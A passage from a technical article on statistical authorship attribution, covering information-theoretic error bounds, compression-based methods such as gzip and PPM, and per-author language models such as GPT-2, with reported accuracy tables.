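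| Margin (bits per token) | Standard deviation | Tokens for 2 candidates | Tokens for 50 candidates | Tokens for 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 60 | 138 | 201 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 136 | 313 | 455 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2,165 | 4,998 | 7,275 |

Going from 2 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the required text by less than three and a half. A single rival who writes like A can increase it far more. If 48 rivals have a margin of 0.2 bits and the last has a margin of 0.05 bits, that last rival raises the requirement to over 2,000 tokens. Long lists are hard partly because they are more likely to include such a rival.

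Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, gives a minimum that applies to every method. Suppose we have a method's guess and want to know the true author. We first need to know whether the guess is right, which takes at most h(e) bits on average, where e is the error rate and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e). If it is wrong, we need at most log₂ (K − 1) bits to pick out the right candidate. The uncertainty that remains after reading the text therefore satisfies

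H(author | text) ≤ h(e) + e log₂ (K − 1)

If K candidates are equally plausible before the text is read, the uncertainty about the author is log₂ K bits. The text must reduce this to the level that the chosen error rate allows. For 50 candidates and an error rate of 1 per cent, that requires 5.5 bits of information about the author.

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the amount of text needed. For A and B, an error rate of 1 per cent requires 0.92 bits of information, and each connective supplies at most 0.061 bits on average. No method could therefore reach that rate with fewer than about 15 connectives, and the best method needs about 60.

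### Authors known only through samples

All of these results except Fano's inequality assume known distributions. In 1989, Michael Gutman analysed a test for the case in which the investigator has only samples. Zhou and colleagues describe it for independent tokens. Let α be the number of tokens of A's known writing divided by the number in the questioned document. The test compares the token frequencies in the two texts using a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence:

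GJS(P, R, α) = α D(P‖M) + D(R‖M), where M = (αP + R) / (1 + α)

P holds the frequencies in the known writings, R those in the questioned document, and M those in the two texts combined. The test attributes the document to A if the divergence is at most a chosen threshold.

This is the earlier comparison between one author and two, without the extra bits needed for learning. The divergence multiplied by the length of the questioned document is the number of bits saved by fitting each text separately. For the texts with counts of (8, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 8), the divergence is 0.12 bits per word, which gives the saving of 2.0 bits over 16 words.

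Gutman proved that the test is optimal among those that guarantee, whatever the true distributions, that the probability of rejecting A's own text falls at a given exponential rate. For long texts, none of these tests has a lower probability of accepting B's text. Zhou and colleagues show that if the probability of accepting B's text must also stay below a fixed limit, the fastest rate any test can guarantee is GJS(P_A, P_B, α). They note that B's known writings do not improve this rate, so the investigator can leave them out.

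The rate is zero when α is zero and approaches the KL divergence D(P_B‖P_A) as α grows. For A and B, the rate is 0.12 bits per word with equal amounts of known and questioned text, about half the 0.25 bits per word possible with unlimited known text. With ten times as much known text as questioned text, it is 0.23 bits per word.

A longer questioned document cannot make up for a small sample of known writing. The table shows the total exponent (the rate multiplied by the number of questioned words) when only 100 of A's connectives survive. A total of 10 bits means a guaranteed error of roughly 2⁻¹⁰.

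| Connectives in the questioned document | Total exponent with 100 known connectives | Total exponent with known distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 bits | 2.5 bits |
| 100 | 12.3 bits | 25 bits |
| 1,000 | 22.6 bits | 250 bits |
| unlimited | 25 bits | unlimited |

With an endless questioned document, the investigator would know its author's habits exactly, but the 100 known connectives would still leave A's habits uncertain.

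If the court instead fixes the probability of rejecting A's own text, the probability of the other error falls at a rate given by a Rényi divergence, a generalisation of the KL divergence. With equal amounts of text, this rate is 0.13 bits per word for A and B. *Universal Neyman-Pearson Classification with a Known Hypothesis* (2022) confirms that this rate, too, approaches the full KL divergence as the known writings grow.

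On short texts these rates are too optimistic, and Zhou and colleagues derive a correction for chance variation. When A and B have 60 connectives each, and the chance of accepting B's text is limited to 5 per cent, the correction cancels nearly all of the exponent. The correction omits smaller terms that could matter at this length, but 60 connectives from each writer clearly give much weaker guarantees than 60 connectives and two known distributions.

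*Achievable Error Exponents for Two-Phase Multiple Classification* (2022) restates Gutman's result that, with several candidates, the two most similar ones limit the guaranteed rate for the whole list. Gutman's test for several candidates can return no name, and a faster guaranteed rate would require it to do so too often when the author is one of those two.

### Texts by language models

When the candidates are language models, the investigator may know their distributions exactly, because anyone can run an open model and read the probability it gives to each possible next token. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, used this to prove error bounds for texts of finite length. Their test applies the likelihood rule to two groups of models, such as those an employer permits and those it forbids, and chooses the group containing the model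 with the lowest average surprisal on the text.

The bounds hold even when tokens depend on one another. At each position, the next token has an expected surprisal given all the tokens before it. The difference between its actual and expected surprisal has an expected value of zero, whatever came before. Mathematicians call such a sequence martingale differences, and its sum stays small in much the same way as a sum of independent errors. The average surprisal of a text therefore stays close to the corresponding cross-entropy, and the probability of a deviation of any given size falls exponentially with the text's length.

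The proof requires the average KL divergence from one model to the other to be at least some positive number along practically every text the first model generates. A basic version of the theorem also requires every possible token to have at least a fixed minimum probability. Another version instead caps the surprisals, with a correction that keeps each model's own average the same.

With a cap at a probability of one in a thousand and a separation of 1 nat (1.44 bits) per token, Radvand and colleagues calculate that 440 tokens guarantee an error of at most 1 per cent between two models. The required length grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, and their formula gives about 810 tokens for one model against 49 others. Halving the separation, however, quadruples the required length. At 0.2 bits per token, the guarantee would need about 23,000 tokens, compared with 136 in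 the earlier illustration. It needs more because it allows for the worst case, in which the evidence from a single token can vary by up to 10 bits in either direction, whereas the illustration assumed a standard deviation of 1 bit.

Radvand and colleagues also prove that, for some pairs of models, no test can make both errors fall faster than exponentially.

In experiments, four open models each wrote 300-token texts when given the first 30 tokens of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. Each model was then tested against the other three. The test wrongly attributed at most 2 per cent of the other models' texts to the model under test. It missed at most 4 per cent of a model's own texts, except for Llama 3, where it missed 14 per cent of the news texts and 10 per cent of the Wikipedia texts. The four models also included Llama 2, from the same family. Closely related candidates are thus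 hard to separate even when their distributions are known.

Human authors are even harder to tell apart, because the investigator has only an estimate of each author's distribution, and the margin may be negative. A language model's true distribution can be used as its author model, so the margin is the full KL divergence, which is positive whenever the models differ. Radvand and colleagues also have a test for whether one particular model wrote a text, without any list of rivals, which compares the text's average surprisal with the model's entropy. The investigator can calculate this entropy for a language model but not for a person.

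### Measured accuracy at different lengths

In *ALMs*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024) measured how accuracy depends on text length for human authors. They adapted one language model to each of 50 bloggers and each of 50 news writers, then shortened the questioned texts. The figures are averages over authors, and random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy | Tokens needed for blogs | Tokens needed for news | Minimum information about the author |
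|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 20 | 70 | 2.4 bits |
| 70 per cent | 40 | 400 | 3.1 bits |

The last column applies Fano's inequality. To allow 70 per cent accuracy, the first 40 tokens of a blog post must supply an average of at least 0.077 bits per token about its author. For 400 tokens of news, the minimum is 0.008. This information includes topic, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that topics may have raised their scores. They also had about three times as much text per blogger as per news writer, so from Gutman's analysis we would expect better results for blogs even if both groups were equally distinctive.

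Accuracy improves much more slowly with length than the simple formulas predict. If all 50 candidates were equally easy to tell apart, and their models' scores followed independent normal distributions, 70 per cent accuracy would take about a quarter more text than 60 per cent, and 99 per cent about four times as much. For news, 60 per cent accuracy took 70 tokens, so 99 per cent should have taken fewer than 300 and 70 per cent fewer than 90, but reaching 70 per cent took 400.

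Differences between authors explain part of the gap. The method identifies distinctive writers from a few words, so accuracy rises quickly at first. Most of the remaining errors involve writers who resemble someone else on the list. Even on full-length texts, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent for only 31 of the 50 news writers.

Radvand and colleagues found that the detection rate levelled off as texts got longer when they distinguished human texts from those of a known language model. With false accusations held to 1 per cent, the rate usually came within two percentage points of its 150-token value at a length somewhere between 30 and 150 tokens. The rate could still be well short of 100 per cent after levelling off, and for one model's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, the test detected only 72 per cent of 300-token texts.

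### Dependence and shifts within a text

The formula for the required number of tokens treats each token as new evidence, but real texts often repeat the same evidence. If a character's name does not appear in B's known writings, B's model may give it a low probability several times in the same story, although the investigator learns of its absence only once. A perfect model would adjust after the first occurrence, but fitted models do so only partly.

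Such repetition makes the total more variable without increasing its drift. Suppose that the ratios of neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.3, which falls to 0.09 two tokens apart, 0.027 three apart, and so on. The variance of the total is then 1.86 times as large, and the earlier illustration requires about 250 tokens instead of 136.

The total for a text can also hide a second writer. Suppose that A wrote 600 tokens of a letter and copied the other 400 from B, and that each part favours its actual writer by 0.2 bits per token. The total is 120 − 80 = 40 bits in favour of A, or odds of about a trillion to one. But these odds compare only two hypotheses, that A wrote every word or that B did, and both are false. A plot of the running total will rise in A's passages and fall in B's.

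Differences between a writer's documents limit accuracy, however long the text is. Suppose A's margin over B averages 0.2 bits but varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.1, because A writes more like B on some subjects or to some readers. At 136 tokens, the error is then about 6 per cent instead of 1. Even with unlimited text, it stays at about 2.3 per cent, because B's model fits that share of A's documents better than A's own model does.

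## How well did ordinary compression programs identify authors?

Before neural language models were available, researchers could already get code lengths from the programs that shrink files on any computer. Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto (2002), in *Language Trees and Zipping*, brought the idea wide attention with gzip. They compressed a text a by a known author, attached a piece x of the questioned document to its end, and compressed the longer file. If L is the compressed length in bits, the growth is

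L(ax) − L(a)

This growth is the number of extra bits gzip uses to encode x after a, the same quantity as in the minimum description length comparison but with gzip as the code. Dividing it by the number of characters in x gives an estimate of the cross-entropy. The method attributes x to whoever wrote the known text with the smallest growth.

### How gzip turns repeated strings into evidence

Gzip uses LZ77, an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. It reads a text from left to right. At each point it finds the longest string starting there that has already occurred, and replaces it with a pointer that gives the distance back to the earlier copy and the number of characters to repeat. If it finds no earlier copy, it stores the character itself.

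A pointer to a string of n characters at a distance d takes roughly log₂ d + log₂ n bits. Suppose the questioned document contains the 14-character phrase "upon the whole", and A used it 1,000 characters earlier. The pointer takes 13.8 bits. B never used the phrase, but wrote "upon " 8,000 characters back and "the whole" 500 characters back. When gzip compresses the phrase after B's text, it needs two pointers, of 15.3 and 12.1 bits, so the phrase contributes nearly 14 bits of evidence for A.

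The distance stands in for probability. A string that starts at one position in a thousand typically last occurred about 1,000 characters back, and encoding that distance takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is the string's surprisal. The bits for the string's length are overhead. For an ergodic source, LZ77's compressed length per character approaches the entropy as the text grows, but very slowly. *Artificial sequences and complexity measures* (Baronchelli, Caglioti and Loreto, 2004) gives the excess as proportional to log log L / log L for a text of L characters. With base-2 logarithms, this ratio is 0.26 at 32,768 characters and still 0.22 at a million.

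### Ninety Italian texts

Benedetto and colleagues tested the method on 90 texts by 11 Italian authors, from Dante to Italo Svevo. They treated each text in turn as the questioned document and the other 89 as the known texts. The nearest text was by the right author in 84 cases (93.3 per cent), and at least one of the two nearest texts was by the right author in 89 cases.

Differences between periods were enough to decide some of these attributions, since Dante wrote six centuries before Svevo, but they do not explain the whole result. Sixty of the texts are by seven authors from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the method got 56 of them right. It also got 17 of 18 right for Machiavelli and Guicciardini, who were contemporaries in Florence and both wrote about politics and history. Subject matter is harder to rule out. Emilio Salgari, for instance, wrote series of adventure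 novels, and LZ77 finds repeated strings such as a hero's name that recurs from book to book.

### The quarrel over a simple baseline

Within weeks, Microsoft researcher Joshua Goodman objected in *Extended Comment on Language Trees and Zipping* that the idea was old, the program slow and the accuracy poor. His evidence came from sorting messages by topic, not by author. The task was to identify which of 20 internet discussion groups a message came from, using the 18,828 messages in the 20 Newsgroups collection. Goodman held out 192 messages and compared gzip with a naive Bayes classifier, which applies the likelihood rule to groups instead of authors. The classifier estimates each group's word frequencies with add-one smoothing, multiplies the probabilities of the words in a message, and picks the group with the highest product.

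In Goodman's test, naive Bayes made 26 errors (14 per cent) in 5 minutes, and gzip made 91 (47 per cent) in 85 minutes. Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto, in *On J. Goodman's comment to Language Trees and Zipping*, conceded that compression was slower but disputed gzip's error rate. In their own test, gzip classified 173 of 200 randomly chosen messages correctly (86.5 per cent), which matches the accuracy of Goodman's naive Bayes.

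The discrepancy probably comes from whether a message is compared with single messages or with a whole group's messages joined into one file. Dmitry Khmelev and William Teahan, in *Comment on Reply of Benedetto et al*, quote both figures from a later reply by the Rome group, which gives 60 per cent with joined files and 85 per cent with separate ones. Goodman did not describe his set-up in detail, but his running time suggests that he used joined files. Comparing 192 messages with 20 joined files requires 3,840 compressions, or one every 1.3 seconds in his test. Separate files would have required more than 3.5 million compressions.

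Joining the files hurts gzip because it can look back only 32,768 characters. A newsgroup's file contains over 900 messages, and all but the last few are too far back by the time gzip reaches the questioned message. Naive Bayes, by contrast, counts every word in the file. Separate comparison may also have helped for a reason unrelated to modelling. People often quote the message they are replying to, and a program that searches for repeated strings will find the quotation.

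Khmelev and Teahan dismissed the reply's figures as probably meaningless because they seemed to come from a small random subset. But with 200 messages and 85 per cent accuracy, the standard error is only about 2.5 percentage points. That is far too small to explain a gap of 25 points, though large enough to leave open whether gzip or naive Bayes was better. Their point about computing time is stronger, because comparing every message with every other would take about 354 million runs of gzip.

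On novelty, Goodman said that two computer scientists, Ken Lang and Rich Caruana, had tried a compression program on newsgroups by 1995 and not thought the idea worth publishing. A published precedent for authorship was Khmelev's appendix to *Using Letters and Grammatical Statistics for Authorship Attribution* (Kukushkina, Polikarpov and Khmelev, 2001), which defined the same growth in file size. The journal received that article in August 2000, a year before Benedetto and colleagues submitted theirs, and Baronchelli and colleagues later acknowledged that it came first.

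### When the program adapts to the questioned text

The limited window causes a second problem when the questioned document is long. Once gzip has read 32,768 characters of it, none of the candidate's writing is left in the window. After that, every candidate's file grows by practically the same amount, so the rest of the document barely affects the decision.

Even before that point, gzip begins to match the questioned document with itself. How soon this happens follows from the typical length of a match. Let H be the cross-entropy, in bits per character, of the questioned document under the candidate's distribution. A string of n characters from the document then has a probability of about 2^(−nH) of starting at any given place in the candidate's writing. A known text of L characters offers about L places, so it probably contains the string only if n is at most

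log₂ L / H

The same argument applies to matches inside the questioned document, with its author's entropy h in place of H. After m characters of it, these matches are about log₂ m / h characters long. They overtake the matches in the known text when m reaches

L^(h/H)

When the questioned document is shorter than what Baronchelli and colleagues call the crossover length, the growth in file size measures the cross-entropy. As the document gets longer than that, the growth increasingly measures the document's own entropy, which is the same for all candidates.

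Suppose that h is 2 bits per character and that the candidate's writing fills the whole window of 32,768 characters. The crossover then comes after about 12,700 characters for a candidate with a cross-entropy of 2.2 bits, and after 4,096 for a worse candidate with 2.5 bits. Because gzip stops using a poorly matching candidate's text sooner, the growth understates how poorly that candidate fits. Benedetto and colleagues had limited the appended pieces to between 1 and 15 kilobytes and found their results stable over that range.

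One remedy is to let the program search for matches only in the known text. Benedetto and colleagues tried such a read-only version of gzip on the newsgroup messages and again got 173 of 200 right, unsurprisingly, because most of the messages are too short to reach the crossover. Pinho, Pratas and Ferreira used a related measure in *Authorship Attribution Using Relative Compression* (2016) and attributed every text in their collection correctly. They also found that better compression went with better attribution under their measure, which was not always true of other compression-based measures.

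Baronchelli and colleagues tried another remedy on 87 Italian texts by the same 11 authors. They listed all the repeated strings that LZ77 found in a text and joined randomly chosen ones into artificial texts of 30,000 characters. These are gibberish, but they fit inside the window and represent the whole book, not just its last pages. Comparing artificial texts raised the number of correct attributions from 81 to 86. The one remaining error was attributing Machiavelli's *L'Asino*, which is in verse, to Dante, who also wrote verse.

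### Eighty-two Russian writers

Khmelev's appendix describes a harder test. He took 82 authors who wrote in Russian or had been translated into it, held out one randomly chosen text by each, and joined each author's remaining texts into one file. Random guessing would attribute one text correctly on average. *On an Application of Relative Entropy*, by Khmelev and Teahan, used the results to argue against Benedetto and colleagues. The table shows some of the results.

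| Method | Texts attributed correctly, out of 82 |
|---|---|
| rarw | 71 |
| Letter pairs (first-order Markov chain) | 69 |
| rar | 58 |
| rk | 52 |
| gzip | 50 |
| ppmd5 | 46 |
| 7zip | 39 |
| compress | 12 |

The second row shows Khmelev's letter-pair method, which doesn't use a compression program. For each candidate, Khmelev counted how often each letter followed each other letter, turned the counts into probabilities, and applied the likelihood rule. The method depends on the order of the letters. In a larger test with 385 texts by the 82 writers, Kukushkina and colleagues identified 73 per cent of the authors from letter pairs but only 7 per cent from single letters. They had removed punctuation and every word that began with a capital letter, so characters' names can't explain the success.

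Letter pairs are a very poor model of a language. By Shannon's estimates, an English letter carries more than 3 bits of uncertainty when only the previous letter is known, whereas gzip needed about 2.6 bits per character in Delétang and colleagues' test on Wikipedia. If Russian is similar, the letter-pair model identified authors better than gzip even though it compresses text less well. The letter-pair model estimates the difference between two candidates' code lengths from much more text than gzip does. It has only about 1,000 probabilities, which it estimates from a candidate's whole file and keeps fixed while it scores the questioned document. The texts in the collection averaged about 250,000 letters, and at that length gzip effectively compares only the last 32,768 characters of the candidate's file with the first 32,768 of the questioned document.

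gzip has limitations besides its window. When Khmelev and Teahan also compared the held-out texts with each known text separately, as Benedetto and colleagues had done, gzip's score rose only from 50 to 53. Chance alone shifts a score near 50 by about four texts either way, so differences of a few texts mean little, but the gap of 19 between letter pairs and gzip is much harder to attribute to chance. The program rarw, which Khmelev and Teahan regarded as highly sophisticated and far beyond plain LZ77, did as well as letter pairs.

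Translations are a useful check on what such methods detect. Kukushkina and colleagues' collection included works by Stanisław Lem in Russian versions by different translators, and letter pairs identified translated authors about as well as Russian ones. *Clustering by compression* used the program bzip2 on three or four texts each by Gogol, Dostoevsky, Tolstoy, Bulgakov and Chekhov. It reports a perfect grouping by author in Russian, but the grouping in English translation contained errors and partly followed the translators.

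### Counting the pieces

Jacob Ziv and Neri Merhav had already provided a theory for read-only matching in 1993, when they showed how to estimate KL divergence from two sequences without fitting a model to either. Their method, cross-parsing, cuts the questioned text z into pieces, each the longest string that occurs somewhere in the known text x. Fewer pieces indicate that the texts are more alike.

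Pereira Coutinho and Figueiredo (2008), in *Information Theoretic Text Classification Methods Evaluation*, illustrate this with two binary strings of 11 digits. If x is 10010100110 and z is 01111000110, the pieces are 011, 110 and 00110, so the count c(z|x) is 3. A second count, c(z), comes from cutting z without reference to x, so that each piece is the shortest string that has not yet been a piece. This gives 0, 1, 11, 10, 00 and 110, a count of 6. For two texts of n characters, the estimated divergence is

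(1/n) [c(z|x) log₂ n − c(z) log₂ c(z)]

The first term approximates the encoded length of z when each piece is a pointer to one of n places in x, which is a cross-entropy. The second approximates the encoded length of z by itself, which is its entropy. Ziv and Merhav proved that the estimate approaches the true KL divergence as n grows if both texts come from Markov sources, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones.

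The guarantee is of little use for short texts. In the example, the formula gives −0.47 bits per digit, although a KL divergence is never negative. Khmelev and Teahan had raised the same objection to Benedetto and colleagues' estimates. This problem does not affect attribution, because the second term is the same for every candidate. If the known texts are equally long, the ranking depends only on the number of pieces. Otherwise, the longer text has an unfair advantage because it offers more places to find a match.

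Pereira Coutinho and Figueiredo compared cross-parsing with the gzip method on 86 texts by ten of the Italian authors. They chose the texts themselves because they could not tell exactly which files Benedetto and colleagues had used. Cross-parsing attributed 82 texts correctly and gzip 78, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Cross-parsing gained six texts and lost two in the totals for each author, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Cross-parsing also had access to 65,536 bytes of known text, twice gzip's window.

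A third method uses the Burrows–Wheeler transform to sort the characters of the two texts by their context, then estimates the divergence from the sorted sequence. It was more accurate than cross-parsing on artificial binary sequences of 10,000 symbols, whose true divergence Pereira Coutinho and Figueiredo could calculate. But it attributed only 33 of the Italian texts correctly, and none of the 15 by Grazia Deledda. Its accuracy did not carry over to natural language, where a few tens of thousands of characters contain only a tiny part of the possible contexts. In *An example of mathematical authorship attribution*, Basile, Benedetto and colleagues (2008) combined compression in the style of Ziv and Merhav with counts of short character strings for a real case of disputed authorship.

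### Match lengths and the Dutch students

One can also estimate the cross-entropy, H, directly from match lengths. A typical match in L characters of known text is log₂ L / H characters long, so H is log₂ L divided by the average match length. For 32,768 characters of known text, log₂ L is 15, so an average match of 6 characters gives an estimate of 2.5 bits per character, and an average of 5 gives 3 bits.

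Juola and Baayen applied this kind of estimate to the Dutch student essays, which were much better controlled than the Italian books. The four first-year and four fourth-year students each wrote three pieces of fiction, three arguments and three descriptions, all between about 3,600 and 7,600 words long.

When Juola and Baayen cut the samples to 500 words, accuracy in choosing between two students fell from 73 to 63 per cent. Both figures are far below the 93 per cent for the Italian authors, even though the Italian test had 11 candidates and the Dutch one only two. The students wrote on the same topics in the same period and shared much of their education, so their writing differed far less than Dante's does from Deledda's.

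Cross-entropy did better than the other methods tried on the same essays. An earlier analysis by Baayen and others used principal components, which summarise the main patterns of variation in word frequencies, and found no grouping by author. Linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the combination of frequencies that best separates known groups, mostly did no better than chance. An enhanced version reached 82 per cent, still below cross-entropy's 86 per cent on function words. Juola and Baayen attribute the advantage of cross-entropy to the fact that matches preserve word order, which is lost in a table of frequencies. This agrees with the Russian result, in which pairs of letters did much better than single letters.

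### A compressor that predicts each character

Prediction by partial matching (PPM), which John Cleary and Ian Witten introduced in 1984, is closer to a language model than gzip is. A PPM program counts which characters have followed each short context, gives every possible next character an explicit probability, and passes these probabilities to an arithmetic coder. The length of the coder's output in bits is therefore almost exactly the text's total surprisal.

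PPM reserves some probability for characters that have never followed the current context. It assigns this probability to an escape symbol, and when such a character appears, it encodes the escape symbol and tries a shorter context. In the common variant PPMd, if a context has occurred t times and k different characters have followed it, a character that followed it c times gets the probability (2c − 1)/2t, and the escape symbol gets k/2t. The probabilities of the k characters and the escape symbol add up to 1.

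In *Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution Based on Compression*, Halvani and Graner (2018) show how a program encodes the word "senses" using contexts of at most two characters. After "sense", the program has to encode another "s".

| Context | What has followed it so far | What the program encodes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "se" | n once | escape | 1/2 |
| "e" | n once | escape | 1/2 |
| none | s twice, e twice, n once | s | 3/10 |

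The probability of "s" is the product, 3/40, so it takes 3.7 bits to encode. The program then updates its counts. The next time "se" occurs, "s" will have a probability of 1/4 and take 2 bits. Unlike gzip, PPM therefore gives an investigator the surprisal of every character.

Khmelev and Teahan argued that for any program of the LZ77 type, one can design a version of PPM that classifies texts better. In their own authorship test, however, the unmodified PPM program ppmd5 identified 46 of the 82 Russian authors, no more than gzip did. This is probably because PPM also adapts to the questioned text, and in a novel of 250,000 letters, the counts from the novel soon outweigh those from the candidate's file. A program that predicts better may also adapt faster, which shortens its code for every candidate without helping to tell them apart. Holding the counts fixed while scoring the text would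 avoid this.

Halvani and Graner tested PPMd where the known and questioned texts came from different domains, such as different genres or topics. They joined each candidate's known texts into one document and used contexts of up to six characters. If C is a compressed size, x the known document and y the questioned one, their measure of similarity rests on

[C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)] / √(C(x) C(y))

The numerator is the space saved by compressing the two together. Ranking candidates for a given questioned document by this saving alone would be the likelihood rule. Dividing by the square root of C(x) penalizes candidates with more known writing, though less than normalized compression distance does. In the earlier example, where A's writings compress to 200,000 bytes and B's to 20,000, the savings of 800 and 200 bytes become scores of 0.040 and 0.032. A wins, as it would under the likelihood rule,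 but B would have won with a saving of 300 bytes.

The method came third of 11 entries in the 2018 competition of PAN, a series of shared tests in authorship analysis. Its average macro-F1 was 0.629 on problems in English, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish. (F1 combines the share of a candidate's texts that a method correctly attributes with the share of its attributions to that candidate that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over the candidates.) It beat a standard classifier trained on short character strings on nine of the ten practice problems, which had 5 or 20 candidates each, a strong result for a program with no training stage and default settings. Halvani and Graner say they do not know whether the compression model captures anything that could be called writing style.

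If accuracy depends on how closely a file size approximates a likelihood, computing the likelihood directly should do better. *Inference through innovation processes tested in the authorship attribution task* describes such an experiment. One version of its method uses LZ77 only to find repeated strings, treats these as the tokens of the text, and gives them explicit probabilities. If the first t tokens include k different ones, a token that has occurred c times has probability (c − α)/(θ + t), and a new token has probability (θ + αk)/(θ + t) multiplied by its share of a general vocabulary. With α = 1/2 and θ = 0, the two fractions are the probabilities that PPMd gives to a familiar character and to the escape symbol. This method instead fits α and θ separately to each author, so new tokens are more probable under the model of a writer who often introduces them.

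On English, Italian and Polish literature, this likelihood method was consistently more accurate than estimating cross-entropy by compression. Its designers tuned the type of token, the length of the passages and other settings for each collection on training texts, so some of its advantage may come from that tuning.

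## How is an author's likelihood computed with a large language model?

A PPM program starts with no knowledge of English and learns it only from the candidate's file. A large language model has already learned English through pretraining, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters to predict the next token in billions of words of text. It then only has to learn from the candidate's known writings how the candidate departs from general English. An investigator can either train a copy of the model further on those writings or put a sample of them in the prompt, the text given to the model before it makes predictions.

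### Two ways to make an author model

Let θ₀ be the parameters of the pretrained model, or base model. For further training, the investigator copies the base model once for each candidate and adjusts the copy's parameters to lower the average surprisal of that candidate's known writings. A's copy ends up with parameters θ_A, and its code length for the questioned document x is

L_A(x) = −Σ log₂ Q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ_A)

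With prompting, the parameters stay the same for everyone, and a sample a of A's known writing comes before the questioned document:

L_A(x) = −Σ log₂ Q(xᵢ | a, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ₀)

The sum covers only the tokens of x. This is the quantity L(ax) − L(a) that Benedetto and colleagues measured with gzip.

With both methods, all the author models come from one base model and split the text into the same tokens, so their perplexities are comparable. Each author model also starts from general English, which makes a small sample of the author's writing less of a problem. But a prompt has to fit into the context window, the longest stretch of text the model can read at once, whereas further training can use any amount of known writing.

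The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. Suppose an investigator trains the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 130,000 tokens by one candidate for 100 passes. This takes about 10¹⁶ operations and produces a model of about half a gigabyte, which can then score a document with very little computation. Prompting a model of 70 billion parameters with a 350-token sample and scoring a 350-token document takes about 10¹⁴ operations per candidate, and must be repeated for each document. In this example, prompting has used as much computation as training after about 100 documents. With either method, an investigator can add a candidate without retraining the models of the others, as Stropkay and colleagues note for separately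 trained models.

### Early neural author models

*Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) trained a small neural network for each of several courses and attributed sentences to instructors by perplexity. Each network predicted a word from the three before it. On held-out text the networks' average perplexity was 67.3, slightly better than the 69.0 of ordinary n-gram models. The test deliberately included two courses by the same instructor, which the networks confused with each other more often than the n-gram models did. This suggests that the networks responded more to the instructor and less to the subject.

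A later method, the per-author language model (pALM), started from BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in 2018. All candidates share BERT, but each has a separate output layer, or head, trained on that candidate's writings. The method chooses the author whose head gives the lowest perplexity on the disputed text. Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2022), in *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification*, compared pALM with three other attribution methods, and it had the lowest average accuracy. Training was also so slow that they left pALM out of their tests on the larger collections.

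One possible reason is that BERT is a masked model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, whereas the chain rule requires each token to be predicted from only the tokens before it. In "New York", for example, each word makes the other almost certain, so multiplying BERT's two predictions could give a number close to 1, although few texts consist of that phrase. Such a score is not the probability of a text and does not correspond to a code length.

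*The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) describes a variant with a separate model for each author, again starting from BERT or a similar model. The variant corrects each perplexity for that model's average on a further set of texts, because some models give high or low scores to every text. The paper criticizes this correction because it assumes the investigator has a set of test texts, when a real case may involve only one document.

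### One GPT-2 for each candidate

In their 2025 article, Huang and colleagues replaced the shared model with a complete GPT-2 for each candidate. GPT-2 is a causal model, which predicts each token only from those before it, so its perplexity corresponds to a likelihood. They trained each copy on 100 passes through its candidate's known writings, using the same settings for all, and attributed each questioned document to the author whose model had the lowest perplexity.

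They tested the method on blogs (Blogs50), news agency reports (CCAT50), articles from the *Guardian* and film reviews (IMDB62). They split each collection at random into 80 per cent of texts for training and 20 per cent for testing, and repeated this five times. The accuracies in the table are macro-averages, so each author counts equally however many texts they wrote.

| | Blogs50 | CCAT50 | Guardian | IMDB62 | Mean |
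|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 50 | 50 | 13 | 62 | |
| Tokens per candidate, training and test | 162,000 | 50,000 | 36,000 | 348,000 | |
| Average length of a text in tokens | 122 | 506 | 1,052 | 349 | |
| One GPT-2 per author | 83.6% | 74.9% | 94.5% | 99.5% | 88.1% |
| N-gram classifier | 72.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 98.8% | 87.0% |
| PPM | 72.2% | 69.4% | 86.3% | 95.9% | 81.0% |
| pALM | 69.3% | 63.4% | 66.6% | 90.4% | 72.4% |

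The n-gram classifier counts short sequences of characters and parts of speech, along with some summary statistics, and learns which combinations separate the authors, without using likelihoods. Its mean accuracy is 1.1 points below GPT-2's, and GPT-2 is ahead because of its results on the blogs. On the other three collections, the n-gram classifier averages 91.8 per cent and GPT-2 averages 89.6. The gap on CCAT50 is no larger than the variation between random divisions of the texts. On the Guardian articles, the accuracies for individual authors correspond to about seven errors in 131 texts, and four of them involve the writer with the shortest articles.

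Huang and colleagues emphasise that their method does best on short questioned documents. But the two collections with the shortest texts, Blogs50 and IMDB62, also have the most writing per candidate, so either could explain the result. Tyo and colleagues had already found that the n-gram classifier did better with fewer than about 50,000 words per author, and a BERT classifier did better with more than 100,000. GPT-2 follows the same pattern. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that all four collections contain a lot of writing per author, and that real cases may have far less.

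The amount of text does not explain the differences between authors within a collection. Accuracy was 99.5 per cent for one blogger with about 64,000 tokens but only 43.5 per cent for another with 167,000. Among the news writers, it ranged from 14 to 100 per cent. When the method failed, it often still ranked the true author near the top. The five likeliest candidates included the true author for 93 per cent of the blog posts and 94 per cent of the news reports, so the method could shorten a list of suspects even when it could not identify the author.

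It is unclear which change produced the large lead over pALM. Huang and colleagues conclude that a single shared model cannot capture the differences between authors, but they also replaced a masked model with a causal one and trained all the parameters, whereas pALM trains only a head. Tyo and colleagues had no pALM results for Blogs50 or IMDB62, so the figures for those collections presumably come from later runs.

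### Which tokens decide an attribution?

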